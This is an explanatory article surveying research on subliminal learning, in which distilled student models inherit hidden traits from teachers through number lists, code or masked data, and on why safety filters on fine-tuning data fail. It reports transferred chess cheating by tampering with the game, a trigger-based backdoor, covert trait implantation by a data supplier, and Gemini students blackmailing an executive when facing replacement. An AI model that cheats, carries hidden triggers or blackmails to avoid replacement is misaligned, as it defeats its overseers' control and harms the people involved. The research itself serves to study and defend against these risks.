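In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model VulnLLM-R started from. To make a teacher, they gave the model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) that began "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."

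The teacher then continued short sequences of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a teacher with a preference for owls. The teacher was given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asked for up to ten more values of at most three digits. Its continuation starts 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.

Blank and colleagues threw out replies in the wrong format and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the rest for hidden references to cats. Its instructions gave examples, such as the number 9, because cats are said to have nine lives, and the sequence 99, 97, 116, which spells "cat" in the code computers use for letters.

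The student was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, without the instruction about cats. The researchers used rank-8 LoRA to train it on 10,000 of these number sequences, going through them twice. They then asked it 50 questions many times each, including "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Before training, the model answered "cat" 2.0% of the time. After training, it did so 67.7% of the time, averaged over six runs.

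It is less clear what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these experiments all favour the animal in question, so the results cannot distinguish a preference for cats from a tendency to mention them. Blank and colleagues state that a student like theirs never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference, but they mention this only in passing.

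The effect also varies by model and by animal. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, acquired traits much more weakly than Qwen did. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Qwen, and preferences for at least four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer at all.

The training method also makes a large difference. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, named it 87% of the time. Both figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer for each method.

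Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when Feng and colleagues used 500,000 different examples. Going over the same 10,000 examples 40 times worked much less well. Another group had concluded from results like those above that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA, which seems to have been wrong. Still, LoRA is a common way to build a specialist, and it needs far less data to pass on a preference.

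### Other data and other traits

Numbers are convenient for researchers because they have little meaning, but other data work too. Blank and colleagues got the same effect from computer code. They also confirmed an earlier finding that a teacher can pass on a preference for tigers by paraphrasing everyday instructions and answers.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, added seven tasks. In five of them, the teacher continued lists of words (colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals) instead of numbers. The other two were reasoning through common-sense questions and summarising news stories. The researchers also used the teacher's reasoning on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems that Fu and colleagues had used. They trained control students on the same tasks with data from a teacher that had a neutral prompt.

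At least some animal preferences transferred in every task, but the strength varied widely. Lists of names passed on a preference for each of the nine animals that Egan and colleagues tried. News summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but never for giraffes. The researchers do not explain the differences.

Students trained on the two reasoning tasks seldom named the teacher's favourite animal when the researchers asked for theirs in the usual way. They named it more often when the question also asked them to reason first, as they had in training. Feng and colleagues noticed something similar in students trained on numbers. Many answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. A developer who relied on a few direct questions could easily miss an inherited trait.

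A favourite animal is a harmless trait that researchers chose because it is easy to measure. Blank and colleagues also used number sequences to transfer whole manners of speaking. When asked to introduce itself, one student answered that it was a pirate captain. Another answered ordinary questions about rivers and gardens with haiku-style poems.

More worrying traits also transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) lists changed attitudes to political figures and misaligned behaviour among the traits passed on in earlier experiments. Dubiński and colleagues, who got a student to count letters better by training it on unrelated answers, also list sycophancy. They then tested three traits or skills that are harder to produce with a simple prompt.

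The first was cheating at chess. They altered a Qwen model to cheat in a test where the only way to beat the computer opponent is to tamper with the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They then trained students on 100,000 number sequences from this teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers did so in at most 7.3%. Each figure comes from only 64 games per student, but the gap is too large to be chance.

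Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, although trained only on numbers, replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and never to others.

The last skill was predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no model could have known how to do beforehand. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, and the teacher's explained 92%.

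In all three experiments, the main students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which carry much more information than text. A student that trained only on the teacher's text learned the format of the random network's answers but nothing about their values. The backdoor passed through text alone, but the student needed about 3.4 million examples before it first replied in French to a woman's name. So a developer who trains on a modest amount of text has less reason to worry about complicated traits than about simple ones.

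### Why shared weights matter

In all of these experiments, the student started from the same weights as its teacher. The researchers who discovered the effect proved a theorem about this case. In Egan and colleagues' summary, a single small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a short derivation.

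Suppose that fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by D, a list with one change for each weight, and that the student still has the original weights. Let J be the sensitivity of the outputs to each weight, measured on unrelated prompts such as requests for numbers. If D is small, the teacher's outputs on those prompts differ from the student's by about JD. When the student takes one training step of size n to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

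n JᵀJD

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, take its inner product with D, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. A positive result means that the two changes point at least partly the same way. The result is

D · (n JᵀJD) = n (JD) · (JD) = n|JD|²

A square is never negative, so a small step cannot take the student away from the teacher. The result is zero only if the teacher's fine-tuning did not change its outputs on these prompts. The derivation holds even if the prompts are unrelated to the trait.

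This does not imply that the student must acquire the trait. For example, a model might have two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and D = (1, 0). Only the teacher's first weight has changed, which raised its output by JD = 1. The student's step is n(1, 2), so with n = 0.1 its weights change by 0.1 and 0.2. The step's inner product with D is 0.1, and the distance between the two models shrinks from 1 to about 0.92.

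Now suppose the strength of the trait is the first weight minus the second, so that its sensitivity is (1, −1). The teacher's trait has gone up by 1, but the student's has changed by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is the wrong direction. Further training lowers it more, until the student's weights have changed by 0.2 and 0.4 and the trait by −0.2. Training then stops because the student's output matches the teacher's exactly.

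The student went wrong because one output gives too little information about changes to two weights. If the training data also include a second output with sensitivity (2, −1), the student's step becomes n(5, 0), which points directly toward the teacher, and the trait increases. A language model produces many outputs, but it also has billions of weights. Whether a particular trait passes to the student depends on how much of the relevant weight change is reflected in the outputs the student copies.

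Zhang and Chen tested this on small image networks. They trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then taught a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original weights and learned only to match the teacher's outputs on digits. In a narrow network of the simplest kind, the student picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate. In convolutional networks, a type designed for images, it picked up almost none. In the simulated quantum networks that were the paper's main subject, it reached about 95% of the teacher's rate.

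A student model may also acquire a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the intended one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how data from a teacher with one trait changed a student's preferences for others, and found that this sometimes happened.

The derivation has two other limits. First, it covers one small step, whereas real training takes thousands. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the common starting point. Second, it assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A system prompt does not change the weights, so the derivation applies to the cat-loving teacher only to the extent that the prompt acts like a change of weights. Blank and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher on 400 questions and answers, which fits the assumption better. Its student named the cat 19.2% of the time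 after nine passes through the data, a clear effect but much weaker than with the prompt.

### Students built from other models

If the student starts from unrelated weights, it has its own sensitivity, K, and its step is n Kᵀ times the difference in outputs. The inner product of this step with D is n(KD) times that difference, which is no longer a square and so can be negative. For example, if K = (−1, 2) and the difference in outputs is still 1, the step is n(−1, 2), which moves the first weight away from the teacher's. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives its version of the guarantee in the same way, using the fact that two models with the same starting weights have identical sensitivities at those weights.

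Moving towards the teacher's weights would also mean little in this case, because a weight in one network has a different function from the weight in the same position in another. If the networks differ in size, the positions do not correspond either.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training other models on the cat data from Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often each student named the cat.

| Student | Before training | After training |
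|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |

Only the student with the teacher's own weights acquired the preference. The other Qwen2.5 models belong to the same series, but Alibaba pretrained each size separately, and that was enough to stop the transfer. Preferences for cats, dogs and tigers also failed to transfer in the opposite direction, with OLMo as the teacher and Qwen as the student.

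Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with letter counting. They trained Nemotron, a model from a different family, on the Qwen teacher's unrelated answers. Nemotron then counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training on counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the skill.

The strongest evidence against a strict rule comes from much smaller models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used model families whose developers had varied one ingredient of pretraining at a time. They ran each teacher-student pair with many training settings and counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did.

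In tests on Pythia models, the smallest of which had 160 million parameters, 97% of runs succeeded when teacher and student were the same model. The typical successful student's probability for the animal rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different random starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of runs succeeded and the typical rise was 0.8 points, though a few of those students changed much more, one by 61 points. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo models.

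So shared weights are not necessary. But the typical effect without them was tiny, and Tang and colleagues add that their largest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student's general language ability had declined. Feng and colleagues also found some transfer between different base models, which they describe as weak.

Some of the Pythia pairs that Tang and colleagues tested began pretraining with identical random weights but read the data in a different order. Among these pairs the typical rise was 6.0 points, far below the 35.3 for identical models. This fits the derivation, which requires the two models to have the same weights when the teacher's fine-tuning begins. In these pairs, the weights had already diverged during pretraining.

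In on-policy distillation, however, preferences passed between different models about as well as between identical ones. The students' text contained no mention of animals, but the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

Much of that transfer is probably not subliminal in the strict sense. The text never mentioned a bear, but the teacher gave the word "bear" a slightly raised probability, and the student trained directly on that number. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

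### Which specialists are exposed

The most common kind of distillation, from a large model to a small one, mostly avoids the number-list effect because models of different sizes cannot have the same weights. This applies to VulnLLM-R and the CyberPal models, whose main teachers were all larger than they were. If the Qwen results generalize, even a teacher from the student's own family is unlikely to cause the effect when it is a different size.

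The risk applies to students that share the teacher's base model. Suppose a company fine-tunes one copy of an open model until it is very good at finding security flaws, then trains a second copy on the first one's reports because that is cheaper than repeating the process. If the first copy has also learned to cheat, its reports could pass this on to the second, even if the company keeps only those with correct verdicts. Egan and colleagues give the similar example of a politically biased model that writes code for training its successors.

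Nobody has measured how often this happens in commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues note that real datasets are larger and more varied than theirs and may contain material related to the trait. They think this could strengthen the transfer, but they did not test it.

A developer can lower the risk by choosing a student from a different model family from the teacher's, which is easy when several open models of the right size are available. The protection is weaker if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, as in Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, or if the teacher writes ordinary prose, which can carry some traits between unrelated models.

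## What carries the hidden trait: the steering-vector experiments

The derivation for shared weights explains why a student drifts towards its teacher, but not what it inherits. Something must make a model both write slightly different numbers and name the cat as its favourite animal. Blank and colleagues argue that in language models this is mostly a single direction in the internal activations. Their evidence is good for simple traits, but later work has overturned some of their conclusions about the training conditions.

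### Measuring a preference inside the model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it, so the list is a running total, known as the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into probabilities for the next token.

Because the layers only add to this total, a researcher can add to it too. A steering vector is a list of numbers of the same length that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its activations. Earlier researchers had found such vectors for refusing requests and for adopting a persona.

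Blank and colleagues defined two vectors. In the formulas below, x is a request for numbers and h is the model's activations, usually taken at the marker that opens its reply.

v(teacher) = average over x of [h(original model, cat prompt + x) − h(original model, neutral prompt + x)]

v(student) = average over x of [h(student, neutral prompt + x) − h(original model, neutral prompt + x)]

The teacher vector is the average shift that the cat prompt causes. The student vector is the average shift that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers causes, and its formula includes no text about cats.

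The researchers compared the teacher and student vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If activations had only two numbers, and the teacher vector were (2, 1) and the student vector (1, 1), the similarity would be 3/(√5 × √2), or about 0.95. In the experiment, the similarity rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1.

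Some of that similarity could come from features that all the teacher vectors share, so the researchers subtracted the average over several traits. Each student vector still resembled the teacher vector for its own trait, and its similarity to the other teacher vectors was mostly near zero.

### Removing the direction and adding it

The similarity between the two vectors might still be a side effect of something else, so the researchers manipulated the teacher vector directly. They first kept the cat prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers. They then dropped the prompt and added the vector instead. Each time, they trained a new student on the resulting numbers.

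On the student side, the researchers reset a finished student's activations along the student vector to the original model's values, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. They also added the student vector to the original model without fine-tuning it.

The table gives the results for the prompted teacher and for the weaker teacher that they had fine-tuned to prefer cats.

| Intervention | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
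|---|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the teacher writes | Almost no transfer | No transfer |
| Write the data with the teacher vector alone | Preference well above the original model's | Half of the preference |
| Reset the student along the student vector | Over half of the preference disappears | Over 80% disappears |
| Add the student vector to the original model | Preference well above the original model's | 58% of the preference |

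The experiments that removed a vector are more convincing than those that added one, because removal is less likely to produce the right answer for the wrong reason. The researchers chose the layer and the strength separately for each test, and in the main Qwen experiment they added the teacher vector at three times its natural size. They mention that a model steered too hard names the animal in response to any question, even one about its least favourite.

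The four tests gave similar results with computer code and paraphrased instructions in place of numbers, and with LoRA ranks of 8, 16 and 64.

The original Qwen model predicts the cat-loving teacher's numbers with a loss of 0.727 nats per token. Putting the cat prompt back lowers the loss by 0.141. Adding the teacher vector only at the position where the reply begins lowers it by 0.045, about a third as much. The vector at that position therefore misses most of the prompt's effect on the numbers, and a student could be learning some of what it misses. Blank and colleagues accept that their vectors do not account for the whole preference.

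### How a vector gets through meaningless data

A steering vector changes many outputs at once. Some changes have a recognisable meaning, such as more mentions of cats, while others are accidents of how a particular network is wired. For example, the same vector might make a 7 slightly more likely than a 4 after certain numbers, for reasons unrelated to cats.

The filter removes the first kind of change but not the second. A student trained on the remaining data has to reproduce the odd preference for 7s. It can do so by acquiring the vector that caused the preference, but then it also acquires the vector's other effects.

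A close counterpart of the argument about shared weights applies to activations. Let J now be the sensitivity of the outputs to the activations, so that adding a small vector v changes the outputs by about Jv. A step that reduces the squared difference pushes the student's activations by n JᵀJv, and the inner product of that push with v is n|Jv|², which cannot be negative. This is only a sketch, because real training changes weights, not activations. But when the researchers compared the gradients from the cat-loving teacher's numbers with those from ordinary numbers, they found a small, consistent push along the teacher vector.

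If this explanation is right, the vector need not mean anything to pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering teachers directly, without a prompt, while they wrote 100,000 number sequences for each vector. Some vectors made a model talk like a pirate or write like Shakespeare, two had only weak effects on behaviour, and others were random. Every student acquired its teacher's vector, even when that vector was random, but the student's behaviour visibly changed only when the vector could change behaviour.

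So a student that passes a behavioural test may still have inherited something from its teacher that has no noticeable effect, or has an effect nobody thought to test for.

The explanation also predicts that a vector should not work across unrelated models, because the accidental effects differ. The researchers took vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) from both Qwen and OLMo. They steered each model with its own vector and checked whether that helped it predict text from copies of both models that had been prompted to have the trait. Steering helped most reliably when the text came from a copy of the same model. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. With two versions of OLMo built on the same base model, steering one could help it predict the other's numbers, though less than it helped with its own.

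One result fits less well. Steering OLMo with its vectors also made no difference to how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary prose, which the researchers had not filtered to remove mentions of the trait. If part of a vector's effect comes from a meaning that all models share, steering OLMo towards cats should have helped it predict another model's text about cats.

### Predicting which animals transfer

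Blank and colleagues also tried to predict which preferences would transfer. For each of 16 animals, they measured how often steering could make the original Qwen model name the animal and how often a trained student named it. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. Steering never worked for the four animals whose preferences had not transferred at all, which included rabbits and frogs. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student showed no preference for them after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it named the peacock about as often as steering had predicted. Steering also predicted transfer in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3.

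Two of the four failures depended on the training settings. When Feng and colleagues used the same Qwen model with a rank-1 LoRA and a higher learning rate, preferences for rabbits and frogs transferred strongly. Steering with an average difference between prompts apparently understates what a student can learn.

Tang and colleagues found that easier steering also went with stronger transfer in Pythia-160M, but they could no longer detect a connection once they controlled for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal. They compared teachers fine-tuned in different ways, so their finding does not directly contradict the result for 16 prompted animals. It does suggest that asking the teacher its favourite animal may be as informative as extracting a vector.

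Data can carry a preference that a student fails to learn. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered samples, no system prompt predicts a teacher's numbers better than the one that generated them. In practice, they recovered the preference from some datasets that had no effect on an ordinary student. Some students trained on such datasets did acquire the preference when the researchers added extra tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model).

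### LoRA, Adam and a dispute about training

Blank and colleagues found that the hidden trait transferred only when they trained the student with LoRA and an adaptive optimiser. After full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B showed no stronger preference than the original models had.

It makes sense that LoRA would help. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so for any input z the adapter adds BAz = B(Az), where Az is a single number. The adapter can therefore only add a multiple of the same vector, B. This is nearly a steering vector, except that its strength can vary with the input. Full fine-tuning can fit the training numbers in many other ways.

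The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so a weight with a gradient of 100 moves 10,000 times as far as one with a gradient of 0.01. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the two weights move by similar amounts.

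In the LoRA students, a small share of the weights had very large gradients. Blank and colleagues argue that under SGD these weights dominate training and overwhelm the weak push along the teacher vector. To test this, they froze the 10% of weights that Adam scales by the smallest factor, which are those with the largest gradients, and trained the rest with SGD at a single learning rate. The preference then transferred. They say they have no principled explanation for why adaptive scaling should be necessary.

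Subliminal transfer probably doesn't require Adam. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that SGD worked about as well as a version of Adam. Blank and colleagues tried the same settings and could not reproduce the result. Feng and colleagues offer a likely explanation, which is the number of different training examples. They gave SGD a learning rate of 3, compared with 0.0002 for Adam, and trained for 4,500 steps. SGD transferred the preference for cats with 100,000 different examples, but not with 10,000 examples repeated 30 times. Training with Adam on the same repeated data did transfer it. Tang and colleagues also got transfer using SGD with full fine-tuning, in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

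The claim about LoRA hasn't held up either, since full fine-tuning also transfers the trait with enough data. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each LoRA rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. Nief and colleagues had reported that transfer was strongest at middle ranks, but they used one learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, training Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images, on 100,000 sequences raised the probability of the trait answer almost as much at rank 256 as at rank 8.

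According to Feng and colleagues, LoRA and large datasets both push training towards simple solutions. A penalty on large weights does this too. A student with a rank-128 LoRA, trained on 10,000 examples, named the cat 0% of the time without a penalty and about 80% of the time with one. This is awkward for developers, because such penalties are a standard way to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much.

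Even in full fine-tuning, a few directions seem to account for most of the hidden trait. Feng and colleagues took a fully fine-tuned student that named the owl 86% of the time and kept only the eight strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. The student still named the owl 86% of the time when they scaled these directions up to the size of the original change, but only 19% of the time without the scaling. These directions are in the weights rather than the activations, but they suggest a similarly simple change.

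More complicated traits may need more than one direction. The backdoor that made a model reply in French to women's names transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, and full fine-tuning did not transfer it at all. A constant vector would carry such a trait poorly because it would push every reply towards French.

### What a specialist's developer would see

Fine-tuning a copy of the teacher's base model with LoRA and Adam on about ten thousand examples creates nearly ideal conditions for passing on a simple preference. Many specialists are trained with LoRA and Adam on about that much data, but fewer start from the teacher's base model, because most students are smaller than their teachers.

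These results are less alarming partly because of the learning rate Feng and colleagues used. They picked the rate that gave the most transfer, whereas a developer would pick the one that gives the best results on held-out examples of the task. When they chose the rate the developer's way, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences barely transferred at any rank.

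The result also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained students under this prompt, then tested them with and without it. At rank 8, a student named the cat in 39.0% of replies under the training prompt, 2.6% with no prompt and 1.0% with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT.

This effect depended mainly on the word "Qwen". Switching on the LoRA addition only at the tokens for that word preserved most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else left little of it. With no system prompt in training or testing, the effect was weaker and depended instead on the formatting tokens that surround every message.

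Specialists usually run under a system prompt that the developer wrote for the job. If the developer used a different prompt in training, a preference like this might hardly show. This is a weak safeguard, since the trait is still in the weights and anyone who restores the training prompt can bring it back. A test for inherited traits can also miss them if it uses a different prompt from the one used in training.

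Full fine-tuning offers some protection, and for some traits the dataset can be large without transferring them. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a preference for dogs transferred under full fine-tuning only with a million different number sequences. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for security reports or medical answers.

### Entangled tokens and diverging teachers

Other researchers have looked for the signal in the data instead of the activations. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation called token entanglement. A model computes the scores of all possible next tokens from the same list of activations. There are far more tokens than numbers in that list, so the scores can't all move independently. Anything that raises the score of "owl" will also raise the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher that loves owls would write "087" slightly too often,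 and a student that learned to write "087" would also raise the score of "owl".

To test whether token entanglement explains the transfer, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) left the entangled tokens out of training. The preference still transferred, so entanglement may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation.

Schrodi and colleagues proposed that divergence tokens carry the trait. At most positions in a list of numbers, a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would write the same thing. At a few positions they would write different numbers, and only those positions contain information about which animal the teacher prefers. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded these positions from training.

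That is strong evidence about where the signal lies, at least in their set-up. It is compatible with the steering-vector account, which concerns what the student acquires from the signal. A teacher with a vector added to its activations would write different numbers at a few positions, and a student could acquire the vector from those differences. It would also make sense that new examples work better than repeated ones, as Feng and colleagues found, because new examples contain new points of divergence.

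It is less clear whether the order of the numbers matters. When Schrodi and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its replies, transfer in Qwen and Gemma fell sharply. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then generated new sequences by drawing every number at random according to those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo-1B. Some models apparently pick up a preference largely from which numbers are common, while others also depend on the context.

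### Choosing data instead of writing it

Developers generally expect fine-tuning to teach the intended behaviour and little else, according to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty. Ishaq Aden-Ali, Shetty and their colleagues (2026) showed how fine-tuning can produce unintended behaviour without any teacher-written data. Their explanation relies on log-linearity, the idea that a prompt's effect on the logarithms of a model's probabilities is roughly additive. If so, the effects of well-chosen ordinary examples can add up to the effect of a prompt that appears in none of them.

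They start with a collection of existing replies in pairs, one preferred and one rejected. Each pair gets a score:

w = [ln π(preferred | with trait prompt) − ln π(rejected | with trait prompt)] − [ln π(preferred | without it) − ln π(rejected | without it)]

Here π is the probability a model gives to the whole reply. Suppose that without a prompt about loving owls, the logarithms of π for the preferred and rejected replies are −40 and −42, a gap of 2. With the prompt they are −39 and −44, a gap of 5. The score is the difference, 3, which means the owl prompt strengthens the preference already in the data. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student to favour the preferred replies, and the student acquires the trait.

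Hu and colleagues used this method on a real preference dataset to make models sycophantic or misaligned, and the effects also appeared in students built from other models. In the number experiments, by contrast, transfer between models was mostly weak or absent. Any model can pick up the meaning in ordinary replies, so part of what passes on here may be a faint but readable bias in the text. The steering-vector account is compatible with this, but its explanation for why traits stay within one model applies only to data without such meaning.

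### A new favourite animal from random numbers

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, removed the teacher. They took about 20,000 requests to continue a list and filled in the replies with uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999, so the numbers themselves could not be biased toward any animal.

They then estimated how training on each number would affect the student's answer. If g is the gradient of the loss for a number and n is the learning rate, a training step changes the weights by −ng. If a is the gradient of the loss for answering "elephant", relative to the average for 16 other animals, the step changes that relative loss by about −n(a · g). Training on the number therefore makes the student more likely to choose the elephant if a · g is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

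Finally, they trained a new student on the same replies but masked the most anti-elephant numbers. A masked number stays in the text, but the student isn't trained to predict it. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-1B named each animal before training, and how often it did after training with the 27% of numbers least favourable to that animal masked.

| Animal | Before training | After masking |
|---|---|---|
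| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |

Masking the most pro-elephant numbers instead reduced the elephant's share to about zero. Masking numbers at random left it at 18% to 21%. The method had little effect for some animals the model rarely named, such as the snake and the orangutan.

The effect came from the whole range of numbers, unlike in the divergence-token account, where a small number of positions carry the signal. Masking any tenth of the numbers changed the elephant's share in proportion to how favourable that tenth was, from 1% at one end to 50% at the other. Presumably, the pushes for and against elephants cancel out in a full set of random numbers, and masking upsets the balance. A biased teacher may do much the same by writing some numbers too often, which would fit what Tang and colleagues found in Pythia.

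Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and are unsure why the method succeeds. It works best in models that treat a multi-digit number as one token. The useful numbers differ between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds, much as the steering-vector account would predict. The choice of scoring model also matters a good deal. When the scores came from the original model instead of a student already trained on the random numbers, the elephant's share rose only to between 25% and 28%.

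The researchers introduced the information about elephants when they chose what to mask. A developer who filters a teacher's answers for correctness isn't trying to introduce a trait, and the results with random masks suggest that a filter unrelated to the trait would have little effect. But a supplier of training data who could calculate these scores for the student's base model might implant a preference just by choosing which parts of the data to mask.

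## Gemini 3 Flash trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro: traits that survive filtering

In the number-list experiments, researchers gave the teachers their traits on purpose, and most of the students that clearly picked up those traits started from their teacher's weights. A commercial model can also have traits that nobody chose, and its developer may use its answers to train the next model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team studied three such traits in Gemini, Google's main model family. For two of them, deleting the training examples most closely related to the trait barely changed the student. When the team kept the prompts but replaced the answers with another teacher's, the trait disappeared.

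### Why the team suspected fine-tuning

A commercial model usually goes through pretraining, then SFT, then reinforcement learning. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an earlier Google DeepMind post in the same series, applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the released versions on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks, so most of the measured behaviour seems to come from pretraining and SFT.

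One reader objected that this might only mean Google's reinforcement learning for safety is weak. The team does not extend the finding to other companies' models. Another reader asked how much of the behaviour comes from pretraining alone, which the comparison doesn't show.

The team had found that deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly as a way to remove the trait, even though SFT matters so much. They wanted to know why.

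### Date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion

The team calls the three traits hereditary. Gemini shows them after SFT alone, and the other models in the comparison mostly don't.

Date confusion means doubting that the year is 2026. The team used 800 prompts to ask each model to summarise documents dated 2026. Another AI model, called an autorater, read the chain of thought and the answer. The score is the percentage of responses in which the autorater found such doubt.

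The blackmail score comes from a modified version of an Anthropic test. In the original, a model that manages a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The score is the percentage of runs in which an autorater judges that the model resorted to blackmail. The team describes the scenario as highly contrived.

The test for negative emotion is the most elaborate. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models a task, often a number puzzle with no solution, and then rejected every answer for several turns. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 10. An apology for repeated failure scores 1 or 2, "Why is my brain struggling?" scores 5 or 6, and incoherent breakdowns get the top scores. When a second AI judge rescored 260 responses, 78% of its scores were within one point of the first judge's. The scale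 measures only the language a model uses, so it can't show whether the model feels anything.

After eight turns of this, more than 70% of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored 5 or higher. Gemini models also scored high, but fewer than 1% of conversations with each model from outside Google reached 5. The DeepMind team used its own version of this test and reported the average score.

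### One set of prompts and four sets of answers

To find out where the traits came from, the team compared Gemini's SFT with that of Olmo 3, an open model that shows little sign of them. The two differ in their pretrained model, SFT prompts and responses to those prompts. The team swapped these one at a time to see which one produces the traits, a method it calls post-training diffing.

Every run used the same student, the base version of Gemini 3 Flash (after pretraining and before SFT), and the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo's SFT data. Only the responses differed. One set was the responses Olmo had trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the same two models that served as teachers for VulnLLM-R. The team generated the other sets by having Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, answer each prompt once.

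If Flash had shown a trait regardless of which responses it trained on, the likely cause would have been its pretraining, or training prompts from which it couldn't learn how to behave in the tested situation. If it had lost the trait even when trained on Gemini's responses, the team would have suspected something specific to the prompts in Gemini's own SFT data.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Flash trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it trained on Olmo's. The results with Kimi and GLM fit the same pattern, so the difference was not specific to Olmo's data. In general, teachers with higher scores had students with higher scores.

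The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more often. A developer therefore can't treat the rate of a trait measured in the teacher as an upper limit for the student.

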